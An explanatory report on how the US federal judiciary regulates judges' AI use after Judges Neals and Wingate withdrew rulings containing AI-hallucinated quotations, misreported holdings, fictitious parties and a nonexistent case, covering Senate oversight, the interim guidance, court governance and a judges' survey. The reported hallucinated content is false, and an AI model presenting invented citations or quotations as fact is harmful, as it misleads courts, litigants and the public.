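# The US federal judiciary's rules on judges' use of AI after the Neals and Wingate withdrawals

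## What went wrong in the two chambers, and who can set AI rules for federal judges?

In the summer of 2025, two US federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers found serious errors in them. One ruling contained invented quotations and misreported cases, and the other named people who had no part in the lawsuit. That October, both judges acknowledged that a staff member had used generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Perplexity that produces new text in response to a request, in preparing the ruling. Generative AI can hallucinate, which means it presents false content, such as an invented case or quotation, as fact. Judges had already been fining lawyers for filing hallucinated citations when these errors appeared in the courts' own rulings.

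The fullest accounts are the judges' own letters to Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the US Courts (AO). Conrad forwarded both letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The letters are short and unsworn, and they leave some questions unanswered.

### The CorMedix opinion

*In re CorMedix Securities Litigation* is a suit by investors who claim that CorMedix, a New Jersey drug company, misled them about its chances of winning federal approval for DefenCath, a solution that reduces infections from catheters. The company asked Neals to dismiss the case. On June 30, 2025, an opinion denying that request appeared on the docket, the official list of the case's filings and orders.

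CorMedix's lawyers spotted the problems and wrote to the court on July 22, in a letter that the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes in detail. The opinion gave the wrong outcome for three earlier cases. For example, it said *Dang v. Amarin* had applied a doctrine under which courts presume that executives know about their core products, when the court in *Dang* had rejected that argument and dismissed the suit. The opinion also attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them. It attributed two more false quotations to the defendants, including a claim by the chief executive that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", which nobody had alleged he said. Because the fraud case depends on what the company told investors about manufacturing, inventing that statement comes close to inventing evidence.

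By then the opinion's errors had come up in a parallel securities case, *In re Outlook Therapeutics*, according to the defence letter described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors. The ABA Journal reported that plaintiffs in another drug-company suit had cited the opinion in their favour and agreed to withdraw the citation after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the mistakes.

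The day after the letter, Neals issued a brief order stating that the opinion had been "entered in error" and telling the clerk of court to remove it. On August 19, Neals (2025) issued a 60-page replacement, again refusing to dismiss the case.

In an October 20 letter to Conrad, Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the opinion without authorization or disclosure. This broke the rules of both Neals's chambers (a judge's own office, including law clerks, interns and assistants) and the intern's law school. The intern had no access to sealed or confidential material. Drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a software check of citations, but Neals wrote that an early draft went onto the docket before any review. He called this "human error" and wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm. That may be right for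 the parties, though the opinion had stood for more than three weeks. He did not explain in the letter who wrote the draft or how it came to be issued as a ruling.

### The Mississippi restraining order

*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* challenges a Mississippi law that bars diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. On July 20, 2025, Wingate's court issued a temporary restraining order, which stopped the state from enforcing parts of the law until the judge could hear fuller argument.

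*Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (Corder, 2025) reported that lawyers on both sides noticed errors in the order. The state attorney general's office asked for a correction on July 22, and the plaintiffs did not object. Law&Crime's *'Never seen anything like this'* lists the errors. Eleven of the twelve plaintiffs named in the order had never been plaintiffs in the case, and two state officials named as defendants had never been defendants. The order relied on declarations by four people, none of which were in the record. It also quoted words that do not appear in the statute as if they did. Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* gives "critical race theory" and "institutional bias" as examples.

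Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version on July 23 and removed the original from the docket. The new version had a July 20 filing stamp but a signature dated July 22, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) noted that the corrected order still cited a 1974 appeals decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not appear to exist.

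On July 28 the state asked Wingate to restore the original and explain the errors. He refused on August 1. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reported his reasoning that the correction fell under Rule 60(a), a federal procedural rule that lets a court fix "clerical mistakes" and oversights. The order did not otherwise explain how the mistakes arose.

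Wingate (2025) gave his account only on October 21, when he told Conrad that a law clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. The rest closely matches Neals's account. Both letters say that an early draft skipped the usual review, and both call it "a draft that should have never been docketed". The shared wording suggests that the judges worked from a common text.

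An unreviewed draft explains the July 20 order well enough, since any reviewer could have checked the names of the parties and the list of declarations against the case file. But it does not explain *Cousins*, which remained in the version Wingate issued after the state complained and which his letter does not mention. Wingate wrote that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm certain information, as opposed to an error in the core legal reasoning or the final judgment. His August 18 ruling, which granted a longer-lasting injunction against the law (Mississippi Center for Justice, *Federal Court Extends Order Blocking Mississippi's Anti-DEI Law, House Bill 1193*, 2025), gives that some support. But reaching the same result twice is weak evidence that his first set of reasons was sound.

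### Grassley's questions and the missing originals

Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on October 6, 2025 and asked for answers within a week. Grassley's letter to Neals (2025) contained eight questions, and Grassley's letter to Wingate (2025) contained nine. He asked whether anyone had used generative AI on any version of the rulings and, if so, which tool, how, and whether they had entered confidential material into it. He also asked what human review had taken place and what had caused each error. Other questions covered the removal of the original rulings, the lack of a "corrected" label on the replacements, new safeguards, and whether the judges let litigants use AI.

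In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had just ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how citations to nonexistent authorities got into a brief. Grassley therefore asked Wingate, but not Neals, how the court distinguished such errors from its own "clerical" ones. Wingate explained what he had meant by the word but did not address the comparison. Neither judge went through his own court's errors one by one. Both judges said they had no AI rule for litigants.

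The sharpest disagreement was over the docket. Grassley asked each judge whether he would restore the original ruling, to preserve what he called a transparent history of the case. The Mississippi attorney general had already argued, on more practical grounds, that the case was likely to go to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and that the parties were entitled to a complete record for that review (quoted in Vance and Bose, 2025, *Did federal judge use AI to write order?*). The state also pointed out that press reports were quoting an order that readers could no longer find on the docket.

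Both judges declined because they did not want anyone, particularly people representing themselves, to cite or rely on a faulty draft. Each added that the docket showed the removal and that the clerk's office keeps a copy under its retention rules. In August Wingate had gone further, taking the view that nothing required a court to preserve an opinion it had corrected, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Clarify How Opinion Came To Include Errors* (2025).

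Removing the original rulings mattered less than the letters might suggest, because both survive as exhibits that someone who knows where to look can read. CorMedix's lawyers attached the June 30 opinion to their July 22 letter to the court, and the state attached the July 20 order to its motion. A withdrawn ruling could mislead litigants, but a court could also address that risk by leaving the ruling in place and stamping it "withdrawn." Wingate wrote that no applicable policy covers how to mark a corrected opinion, so the choice had been his.

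Grassley mistakenly wrote that Neals's August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Footnote 13 mentions it in one sentence, which states that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not mention the false quotations or ChatGPT.

Grassley published the replies on October 23. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, he commended both judges for acknowledging their mistakes and called on the judiciary to adopt "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" AI policies.

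### What each judge changed

Neals already banned generative AI for legal research and for drafting opinions and orders, but he had told staff only orally. He then put the ban in writing for all law clerks and interns. He also wrote that he had strengthened the review of opinions, but gave no details. The ban does not cover ordinary research tools with AI built in, which Neals regards as unavoidable. His citation checker is one of these tools, and his clerks have instructions to verify its results.

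Wingate's letter does not ban AI. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft opinion and order before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal research database, and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule is crude but probably effective against citations to nonexistent cases, and it would have caught *Cousins*. It would not catch the naming of plaintiffs who were never in the lawsuit, so the second clerk's review is the safeguard against that error.

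Each chamber already had a rule or review process that should have prevented the error, but a draft bypassed it. Adding more review helps only if no draft can reach the docket without it, and neither judge described a change to how drafts reach the docket.

### Who could impose a wider rule

These measures apply only to the two judges' chambers. Neals described his written policy as a stopgap until the AO adopts "formal, universal policies", but the AO cannot impose such policies on judges by itself. Several bodies share authority over the federal courts, and most of that authority is local.

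Authority to set AI rules starts with the individual judge, who directs the clerks and interns in chambers and can forbid or permit any tool there. Another judge in the same court may do the opposite. The judges of a district court together make its important administrative decisions and adopt its local rules, which mostly govern the people who appear before the court. Wingate mentioned that his district had not yet adopted a local rule on litigants' use of generative AI.

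Circuit judicial councils have the clearest power to give orders. Each regional circuit has one, made up of the circuit's chief judge and equal numbers of appeals and trial judges. Section 332 of *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, the part of federal law that organizes the courts, requires a council to make "all necessary and appropriate orders" for the effective administration of justice in its circuit. Judges and staff must carry out those orders promptly, and a council can start contempt proceedings against anyone who does not. On its face, this power lets a council require, for example, that every chambers check the citations in any draft prepared with AI. But under the same section, regular court business need not go to the council unless something is impeding the administration of justice, and a judge could object that research and drafting are part of deciding a case.

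Past interventions have tended to concern workload. In *Chandler v. Judicial Council*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a council's order that found an Oklahoma judge "unable, or unwilling" to do his job efficiently and changed his case assignments. According to Law360, the Fifth Circuit removed Wingate from a case in 2016 because he was too slow, and the next year the chief judge stopped new civil cases from being assigned to him because of his backlog. These steps affected which cases the judges heard but did not regulate how they wrote their opinions.

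The Judicial Conference, chaired by the Chief Justice, is the national policy-making body for the federal courts, but its formal power over them is limited. Section 331, which U.S. Courts reproduces, directs it to submit "suggestions and recommendations" to the courts in the interest of uniform management. It can issue orders when it reviews misconduct cases, and its committees work on the national rules of procedure, which are binding. It relies on the circuits to carry out general policy. *Circuit Judicial Council*, an archived guide, lists carrying out the Conference's policy directives among a council's main duties. A Conference policy on AI, backed by the councils, would be the closest the judiciary could come to making a national rule for its own drafting.

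The director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO) works under the Judicial Conference's supervision, according to U.S. Courts' *Governance & the Judicial Conference*. The AO can circulate advice, gather statistics and help courts with procurement and security, but it cannot order a judge to give up a tool, disclose its use or restore a ruling to the docket. It used the word "suggestions" when it told the Senate about its interim AI guidance (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

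Congress wrote these statutes and can change them. It could require courts to keep withdrawn rulings on the docket, or give the Conference stronger powers. It has less power to tell judges how to reach a decision, because Article III of the Constitution places the judicial power in the courts and protects judges' tenure and pay. A single committee has even less power than Congress. Grassley's letters were an oversight inquiry without a subpoena (Bose and Vance, 2025, *US Senate Chairman Grassley asks federal judge in Mississippi to explain*).

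Authority is spread thinly to protect judicial independence. If legislators or senior judges could dictate how a judge works through a case, they could also influence the result, because the research and writing of an opinion are hard to separate from the decision in it. But this also weakens accountability when a judge's work goes wrong. Lawyers who sign court filings vouch for them under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules and risk sanctions, but Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Law360 that no similar rule applies to judges and that lawyers cannot make a judge explain. An appeals court can reverse a bad ruling, and a judge can face a misconduct complaint. Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham, thought that citing nonexistent decisions breaches a judge's duty of competence and diligence. He still considered it "highly unlikely" that either judge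 would face sanctions for a single incident, and expected public embarrassment to take the place of sanctions.

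## What did Conrad tell the Senate, and what does the interim guidance ask of judges?

Conrad sent the two judges' explanations to the Senate with a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, dated October 21, 2025. Identical copies went to Grassley and to Richard Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat. In the letter, Conrad described the AI Task Force, an advisory group of judges and court staff he had set up earlier that year, and the interim guidance, an unpublished memorandum on AI that went to the whole federal judiciary on July 31. He wrote almost nothing about the two rulings.

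### The order of events

The work behind the guidance started before the faulty rulings. Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025) mentioned the task force on April 7, almost three months before Neals's faulty opinion appeared, and Conrad wrote that the AO had been alerting courts since 2024 to the risks that AI tools pose for sensitive information, judicial opinions and procurement. Some press coverage still reads as if the rulings led to the guidance. MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*, for example, opens by reporting that the judiciary released guidance after two judges handed down error-filled orders. The timing is right, since the memorandum went out nine days after lawyers in both cases pointed out the errors.

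No available document shows that the incidents prompted the guidance. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Annual Report 2025* credits the task force with writing it, and Conrad's opening message there does not mention either ruling. Nine days is little time to write a memorandum for the whole judiciary, but it is enough to speed up one that was nearly finished. The contents became public because of the incidents, when Conrad summarized the guidance in response to Grassley's inquiry.

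Conrad said the task force's members were judges, court unit executives (who manage offices such as the clerk's office), and technology and chambers staff from every type of federal court, but he did not name them. By September 2026 the group had 24 members and a chair, the federal appeals judge Sidney Thomas, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a Reuters report. Its job is to identify the issues that AI raises for the courts and recommend new or updated policies. According to the annual report, its recommendations go to the Judicial Conference, so the task force cannot adopt a policy itself.

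### What the guidance asks

The AO has kept the text of the interim guidance private. A judiciary spokesperson declined to share it with FedScoop, according to the site's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reported another refusal. The guidance was still not public in September 2026, according to InternetUA, and no full copy appears to have come out since.

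The public therefore knows the guidance through Conrad's summary and two sentences that Neals quoted in a footnote to his letter. Conrad's letter repeats those sentences almost word for word, though it omits "only" from the memorandum's phrase "only temporary guideposts". The match suggests that he stayed close to the original elsewhere too, although his summary may still leave things out.

The guidance is for all federal judges, chambers staff and other court employees. It allows them to use and experiment with AI, within limits that Conrad described in general terms.

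The most basic limit is that judges and staff should not delegate core judicial functions to AI. Conrad gave decision-making and the adjudication of cases as examples, but he did not say where these functions end. Drafting is hard to classify because a judge who decides a motion and then has software write the reasons has still made the decision, but judges often discover that a decision is unsound by writing out the reasons. Judges already differ on this. Bloomberg Government reported that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI for tasks that include first drafts of orders. One judge surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) lets clerks do research with AI but does not allow it to "reason or write for us". As far as Conrad's summary shows, both practices comply with the guidance.

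The guidance also recommends extreme caution, especially when someone uses AI to help with a novel legal question. Conrad gave no reason, but it is probably that a clerk would have no established answer to compare with the AI's.

Under the interim guidance, users should review and independently verify everything that AI produces. For a legal citation, that has to mean reading the decision itself, since asking the same tool to confirm its answer would not be independent. Anyone who uses AI or authorizes its use remains answerable for the result under the guidance, so a judge who lets a clerk use a chatbot shares responsibility for what the clerk produces.

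On disclosure, the guidance recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether their practice fits with ethical duties, local rules and confidentiality. Conrad's summary doesn't distinguish between a clerk telling the judge that a draft contains AI-generated text and a judge telling the parties. The case for requiring clerks to tell judges is much stronger, because the information stays in chambers and the judge knows to check the draft more carefully. Telling the parties may reveal part of the court's private deliberations and give the losing side something new to attack.

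The interim guidance says courts should consider defining the tasks for which people may use locally approved AI tools, which assumes that a court has approved some. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, told the legal news service Law360 that the country's 94 federal districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments", each trying to work AI out (*How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*). In another Law360 article, *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, he called courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI products and training judges to use them. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues described the judiciary's approved tools as "basically nil", and another was still waiting for access while other courts ran a pilot.

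Conrad listed confidentiality, data security, procurement and AI education among the guidance's subjects but gave hardly any detail about them. An outsider cannot tell, for instance, whether a clerk may put a sealed filing into a commercial product if the vendor promises to keep it private. About 45% of the judges who answered the survey said that court administrators had not provided AI training by December 2025, more than four months after the guidance went out, and another 16% were unsure. These figures are rough because only 112 of the 502 judges who received the survey responded, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Rodriguez co-wrote the survey.

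Conrad also mentioned a proposed website where courts could share how they use AI, along with their local rules, orders and policies. In October 2025 the task force was still evaluating whether to recommend it.

### What force it has, and what it leaves out

Conrad called the interim guidance's contents "general, non-technical suggestions", and the AO has no power to make them binding. Ignoring them does not in itself break a rule, although judges' ordinary duties of competence and confidentiality still apply. Judges may also be stricter than the guidance, as Neals is with his ban.

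Some judges do not treat the guidance as a standard. Neals had a copy but still wrote that he was waiting for "definitive guidance" from the AO. A judge in the survey had banned generative AI in chambers until the AO gave "clear directions". In 2026 Rodriguez told Law360, "There are no standards right now." Taken literally, that overlooks the memorandum, but it fairly describes a system in which every chambers sets its own rules.

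The interim guidance clearly contains no general ban on AI, because the passage that Neals quoted permits use and experimentation. It also cannot require disclosure in every case if it asks users to consider whether to disclose. It is less certain that the guidance includes no penalties and no duty to report AI errors, since this is inferred from Conrad not mentioning them. His omission is still some evidence, because he was writing to senators who wanted to know how the courts were controlling AI, and he had every reason to mention a reporting system or a penalty if the guidance included one.

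A reporting system would be useful even without penalties. Lawyers for the parties found the errors in both rulings, and the judges explained them only after a senator asked. Conrad said the proposed website would collect courts' policies and "thoughtful uses of AI". He did not mention collecting mistakes, though other chambers could learn at least as much from them.

The guidance probably does not cover how to correct a faulty ruling either, since Wingate still knew of no policy on marking one almost three months after the memorandum went out.

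Because the text of the guidance is secret, litigants cannot compare a court's conduct with the advice it received, and law schools cannot teach that advice to students before they arrive as interns. The security sections might give attackers useful information, which would justify withholding those sections but not the recommendations on verification and disclosure, which Conrad has already summarized in public.

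Similar advice is publicly available in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines that the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published in February 2025. Goddard and Rodriguez are among its authors. The guidelines, which Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* reproduces, offer "general, non-technical advice", say they are not exhaustive, and state that judicial authority belongs solely to judicial officers. Conrad's phrasing resembles theirs, which suggests that the task force knew the guidelines, though he did not cite them.

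### Would it have prevented the two faulty rulings?

The guidance came too late for either ruling, but we can still ask which errors the two chambers would have caught by following it.

Verification would have caught nearly all of the errors. In CorMedix, looking up the sources for the company's supposed statements would have shown that the words were not there, and reading the three misreported decisions would have shown that they reached the opposite result. Checking only that each cited case existed would have missed those three errors, because the decisions were real. The Mississippi errors were easier to find, because most could have been caught by checking the case file and the text of the statute. The citation to *Cousins*, the apparently nonexistent case, remained in Wingate's corrected order, which shows why it matters to check all AI output and not only the passages that someone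 has already questioned.

The other recommendations would have helped less. Both judges said their staff had entered no confidential material, so the advice on data security would have changed nothing. The warning about novel questions does not apply either, because the known errors concerned what existing documents said. A rule defining permitted tasks might have helped in Mississippi, where Wingate did not say whether the clerk had permission to use Perplexity. Neals already had a stricter rule than the guidance, and his intern broke it.

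Advice on AI is less likely to influence someone who uses it secretly. The reminder about accountability is addressed to people who approve AI use, but nobody had approved the intern's. A duty to tell the judge would probably have done little either, because an intern breaking a ban has a reason to hide it. Training might do more. Goddard told Bloomberg Government that some student interns learned to write with generative AI and may arrive in chambers "thinking that's fine". A ban explained by the judge in person and in writing would resolve that misunderstanding. So would permission to use AI openly, which would also remove the reason to hide it. Neither would stop someone determined to cut corners, so someone else still has to check the work.

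According to the judges, an early draft in each of their chambers went onto the docket without that check. Wingate called the cause "a lapse in human oversight". Conrad's summary doesn't cover how a draft becomes a ruling. A clerk could follow its advice on verification perfectly, and someone could still docket a draft by mistake before the clerk had checked it. A better safeguard would be a rule that nobody may docket an opinion until the judge has approved that exact version. This rule would also catch errors unrelated to AI.

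### Grassley's call for firmer rules

When Grassley released the letters on October 23, 2025, he called for firmer, permanent policies, warned against "laziness, apathy or overreliance on artificial assistance", and promised to continue his oversight. The Senate Judiciary Committee statement highlighted some of the softest language in Conrad's letter, including the advice to consider whether to disclose AI use, but did not propose a particular rule or bill.

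In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Grassley argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind the parties. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who helped write the Sedona guidelines, made a similar point in the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. He said courts can sanction a lawyer for a mistake or throw out the filing, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law."

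One argument for flexible guidance is that the tools change quickly and courts have little experience with them. Paul Drutz-Hannahs, who led the judiciary's AI pilot work, told FedScoop in May 2025 that the federal courts' decentralized structure was a strength, because one court could test something that others might then adopt. A detailed national rule could also go out of date quickly or prove hard to apply. Even a ban needs a definition of AI, as Neals's exemption for ordinary research tools shows.

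Supporters of AI add that strict rules would give up real benefits. Rodriguez spent about ten months on a 130-page set of findings and conclusions. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public filings. He told Bloomberg Government that with such tools a court could produce a draft, check it and issue the ruling in two months. The two-month figure is his estimate, since he tested the tool on a case he had already decided and knew well. He still requires his staff to clear each new tool with him and to check AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis, both legal research databases.

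Changing technology is a good reason not to set lists of approved products and permitted tasks, which the AO would have to keep revising. It is a much weaker reason not to require the safeguards that these two cases called for. Reading every cited source, telling the judge when a draft contains AI-generated text, and getting the judge's approval before anything reaches the docket would make sense with any tool. The judiciary could have adopted firm rules on these points in 2025 and left the rest open to experiment. In September 2026, more than a year after issuing its "temporary guideposts", it was still working on further recommendations.

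## What have the Judicial Conference and individual chambers done since?

As far as public records show, the Judicial Conference had not adopted a binding policy on judges' use of AI by early December 2026. The interim guidance was still the only national advice. Meanwhile, the Conference's committees took up whether the courts should pay for AI tools that judges and clerks can use for research, a narrower question that may matter more in practice.

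### Switching on AI in the research databases

Federal courts subscribe to legal research databases, whose vendors now sell generative AI features that answer questions and summarize cases. Conrad asked the Conference's committees to consider turning these features on. According to the report of the Conference's March 10 session (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2026), the Committee on Court Administration and Case Management had begun consulting five other committees, including those for the budget, information technology and codes of conduct, and planned to decide after hearing from them. The Budget Committee had discussed the long-term cost of enabling AI across the judiciary. No decision appears to have become public since.

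Judges already had uneven access to AI tools when Conrad's request reached the committees. In the December 2025 survey by Jaitley and colleagues, 38.4% of respondents had used Westlaw's AI research features at least occasionally. One judge wanted to use AI on Westlaw or Lexis but wrote that this was "not yet allowed".

There is a good safety argument for turning the features on. A clerk with an approved tool inside the database has less reason to open ChatGPT, as the intern in Neals's chambers did. These tools can also draw on a library of real decisions, which makes invented cases less likely. But Jaitley and colleagues point out that other errors, such as misstating what a case held, are harder to eliminate. The CorMedix opinion contained three such errors.

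The March report contains no rule on how judges should draft, check or correct rulings. The committee that oversees the handling of misconduct complaints also reported no measure on AI. The Conference's Executive Committee included high standards of conduct and modern technology systems in its priorities for the next two years but did not single out AI.

### The task force's September update

Misuse of AI was among the main topics when judiciary leaders met again in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. After the meeting, Sidney Thomas, who chairs the AI Task Force, described its progress to reporters. InternetUA, relaying the Reuters story, reported that the task force had identified more than 60 issues, from information security and ethics training to probation, public defenders and costs, and had already produced 30 recommendations.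 InternetUA named only one of the recommendations, the July 2025 guidance.

Thomas expected more recommendations within a year, after which the issues would go on the Conference's agenda. The Conference holds its regular sessions in March and September, so a vote could come in March 2027 at the earliest, and may well be later.

Progress has been slow partly because there are many issues to settle. Rules for probation officers or defenders' offices raise different problems from rules for law clerks, and a policy covering them all will take time.

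Thomas also described how courts already use AI. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the previous year, often in handwriting. The court has used AI to turn handwritten papers into readable text. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural requirements. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, said the clerk's office then tells people what to correct, and the software does not reject their appeals.

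These uses carry less risk than drafting an opinion because staff can check the result against the original paper or the written requirement. But a misread word in a handwritten filing could still change what someone is claiming, so the court needs to make sure that whoever decides the case also has the original.

### Proposals on evidence and transcripts

The judiciary's most prominent AI proposal, Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, concerns what parties may present at trial and would not restrict a judge or clerk who uses AI to research or write a ruling. A party offering AI output without an expert witness, such as a facial recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software, would have to show that the output meets the reliability standards for expert testimony. The judiciary published a draft in August 2025 and received mixed comments. Jesse Furman wrote in *Report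 of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee he chairs had decided in May not to recommend action yet. Its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert and would require the party to notify the other side. After the delay, any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

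The *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would create a task force to study speech-to-text software in the courts. Its sponsors are Republican Representative Harriet Hageman, Republican Senator Roger Wicker and Democratic Senator Peter Welch. MeriTalk reported in *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts* that four federal officials and 11 outside experts would examine accuracy, privacy and civil liberties. The bill would not regulate judges' drafting either, and neither withdrawn ruling involved a faulty transcript.

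### What the Northwestern survey found

The survey by Jaitley and colleagues, run from Northwestern University, is the best available evidence of the policies judges have set in their own chambers. The researchers randomly sampled 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, in proportion to the size of each group, and received 112 replies between December 2 and 19, 2025.

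More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but almost a third of those users said they did so "rarely", and only 22.4% of all respondents used AI weekly or daily. The 60% figure is uncertain because 51% of judges, when later asked about particular tasks, said they did not use AI in their work, including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools.

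Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only two of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with 39.8% saying others in chambers used AI for legal research. Those answers are weaker evidence because judges may not know what their clerks and interns are doing, and two respondents said they did not know.

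The survey also asked judges for their policy on AI use by people who work in their chambers:

| Policy | Share of judges | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permitted, including 7.4% who also encourage it | 33.3% | 25–42% |
| No official policy | 24.1% | 16–32% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | 13–28% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% | 11–25% |

The remaining judges, about 5%, have nobody working in their chambers. Formal bans were less common among bankruptcy judges (6.7%) than among magistrate and district judges (about 26% each), although each group had at most 42 answers.

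The policies overlap more than the table suggests. One judge permits and encourages AI but firmly bars using it to generate orders or opinions. Another formally prohibits AI but lets clerks use it for legal research in Westlaw. Clerks in those two chambers may be working under almost the same rule, so the survey is a better guide to how judges describe their policies than to what their staff are allowed to do.

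Training was uneven. In the survey, 39% of respondents recalled court administrators offering it, and roughly three-quarters of them attended. Only 16.7% of district judges, the group that includes Neals and Wingate, had attended training, compared with 40% of magistrate judges. Nearly a quarter of district judges did not know whether training was available, which administrators could easily fix by telling them.

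### How far the figures can be trusted

The ranges in the table come from the standard formula for a survey's margin of error. The margin is widest when judges split evenly on a question. For 112 replies, it is then 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 112), or about 9.3 percentage points. Because the respondents are a noticeable share of all 1,738 judges, a small correction reduces it to 9.0. If half of the respondents gave a particular answer, the true share among all judges would probably be between 41% and 59%.

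This calculation treats the respondents as a random sample of judges. The researchers chose the 502 judges at random, but 390 did not reply, and they may differ from those who did. If only 40% of the 390 had ever used AI at work, the share for all 502 would be about 45% instead of 62%, a difference much larger than the margin of error.

Nobody knows whether this bias raised or lowered the survey's estimate of AI use. Interest in AI may have encouraged some judges to reply, but the survey went out less than six weeks after Grassley published the letters from Neals and Wingate, when judges who used AI had a reason not to disclose it. Differences in response rates between types of judge matter less. Bankruptcy judges replied at the highest rate and reported the most weekly or daily use of the three larger groups, but weighting each group by its size still gives a figure of about 22%.

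In June 2026, Law360 cited the survey in reporting that more than half of federal judges were at least experimenting with AI. That is plausible, but too many judges are missing from the survey to establish it.

### Why judges restrict AI or use it

Many of the cautious judges in the survey worried about invented citations. One wrote that they were not exploring AI for now because of errors in other judges' published opinions. Another let law clerks join a pilot of CoCounsel, an AI tool for lawyers, and then banned AI for case research and decisions because everyone in chambers agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits.

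A law clerk in another chambers ran a more informal test. After finishing a legal memo, the clerk asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The result shows why a ban looked sensible to some judges, but it is weak evidence about the products that courts might now buy, because the judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

Better software could resolve those objections, but other judges worry that they and their clerks will lose the ability to do the work themselves. One wrote that they need "a diet of research and analysis" to keep their critical thinking skills. More accurate tools could make this worse, because staff would have less reason to do their own research. A judge could reasonably ban AI for some tasks for this reason, even if it stopped inventing cases.

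Neals's ban is among the strictest practices that judges have described publicly. Rodriguez, the Texas judge, told Law360 that he does not use AI for any adjudicative tasks, but he is working on a generative AI tool for his district that other federal courts could later adopt. His experiment with AI-drafted findings of fact is consistent with his rule against adjudicative use because he had already decided that case. If he used the same method before ruling, he would have to explain why drafting the findings was not part of the decision.

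In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, a trial judge in the same Texas district, argues that using AI for administrative work and to organize material for hearings and opinions would give judges more time for the issues that the parties dispute. The argument is strongest for scheduling and other routine work. Organizing the facts of a case needs more care, because an error there can end up in the ruling. One survey respondent had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified.

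Some magistrate judges go further. Goddard uses AI for some first drafts, and Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, told an American Bar Association conference in March 2026 that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. He described himself as "a little bit of a power user", according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Research during a hearing can keep it moving, but leaves little time to read the cases. Before relying on what the tool found, a judge could tell the lawyers and let them challenge it.

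Bloomberg Law also reported that judges were increasingly exploring the use of AI to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. That sounds like more drafting than the survey found three months earlier. Use may have grown, but judges who speak at technology conferences are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. Procedural histories are among the safer documents to draft with AI because a clerk can check each entry against the docket. A mistake in jury instructions is more serious because it could affect the verdict.

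One judge who responded to the survey took a simpler approach and let both clerks and lawyers use whatever they liked, as long as their arguments had merit and their cases were real. "I care about the result being correct," the judge wrote. This policy avoids having to define AI and holds people responsible for errors from any source. But it works only if someone checks the result, and a judge with a heavy caseload cannot personally check every citation.

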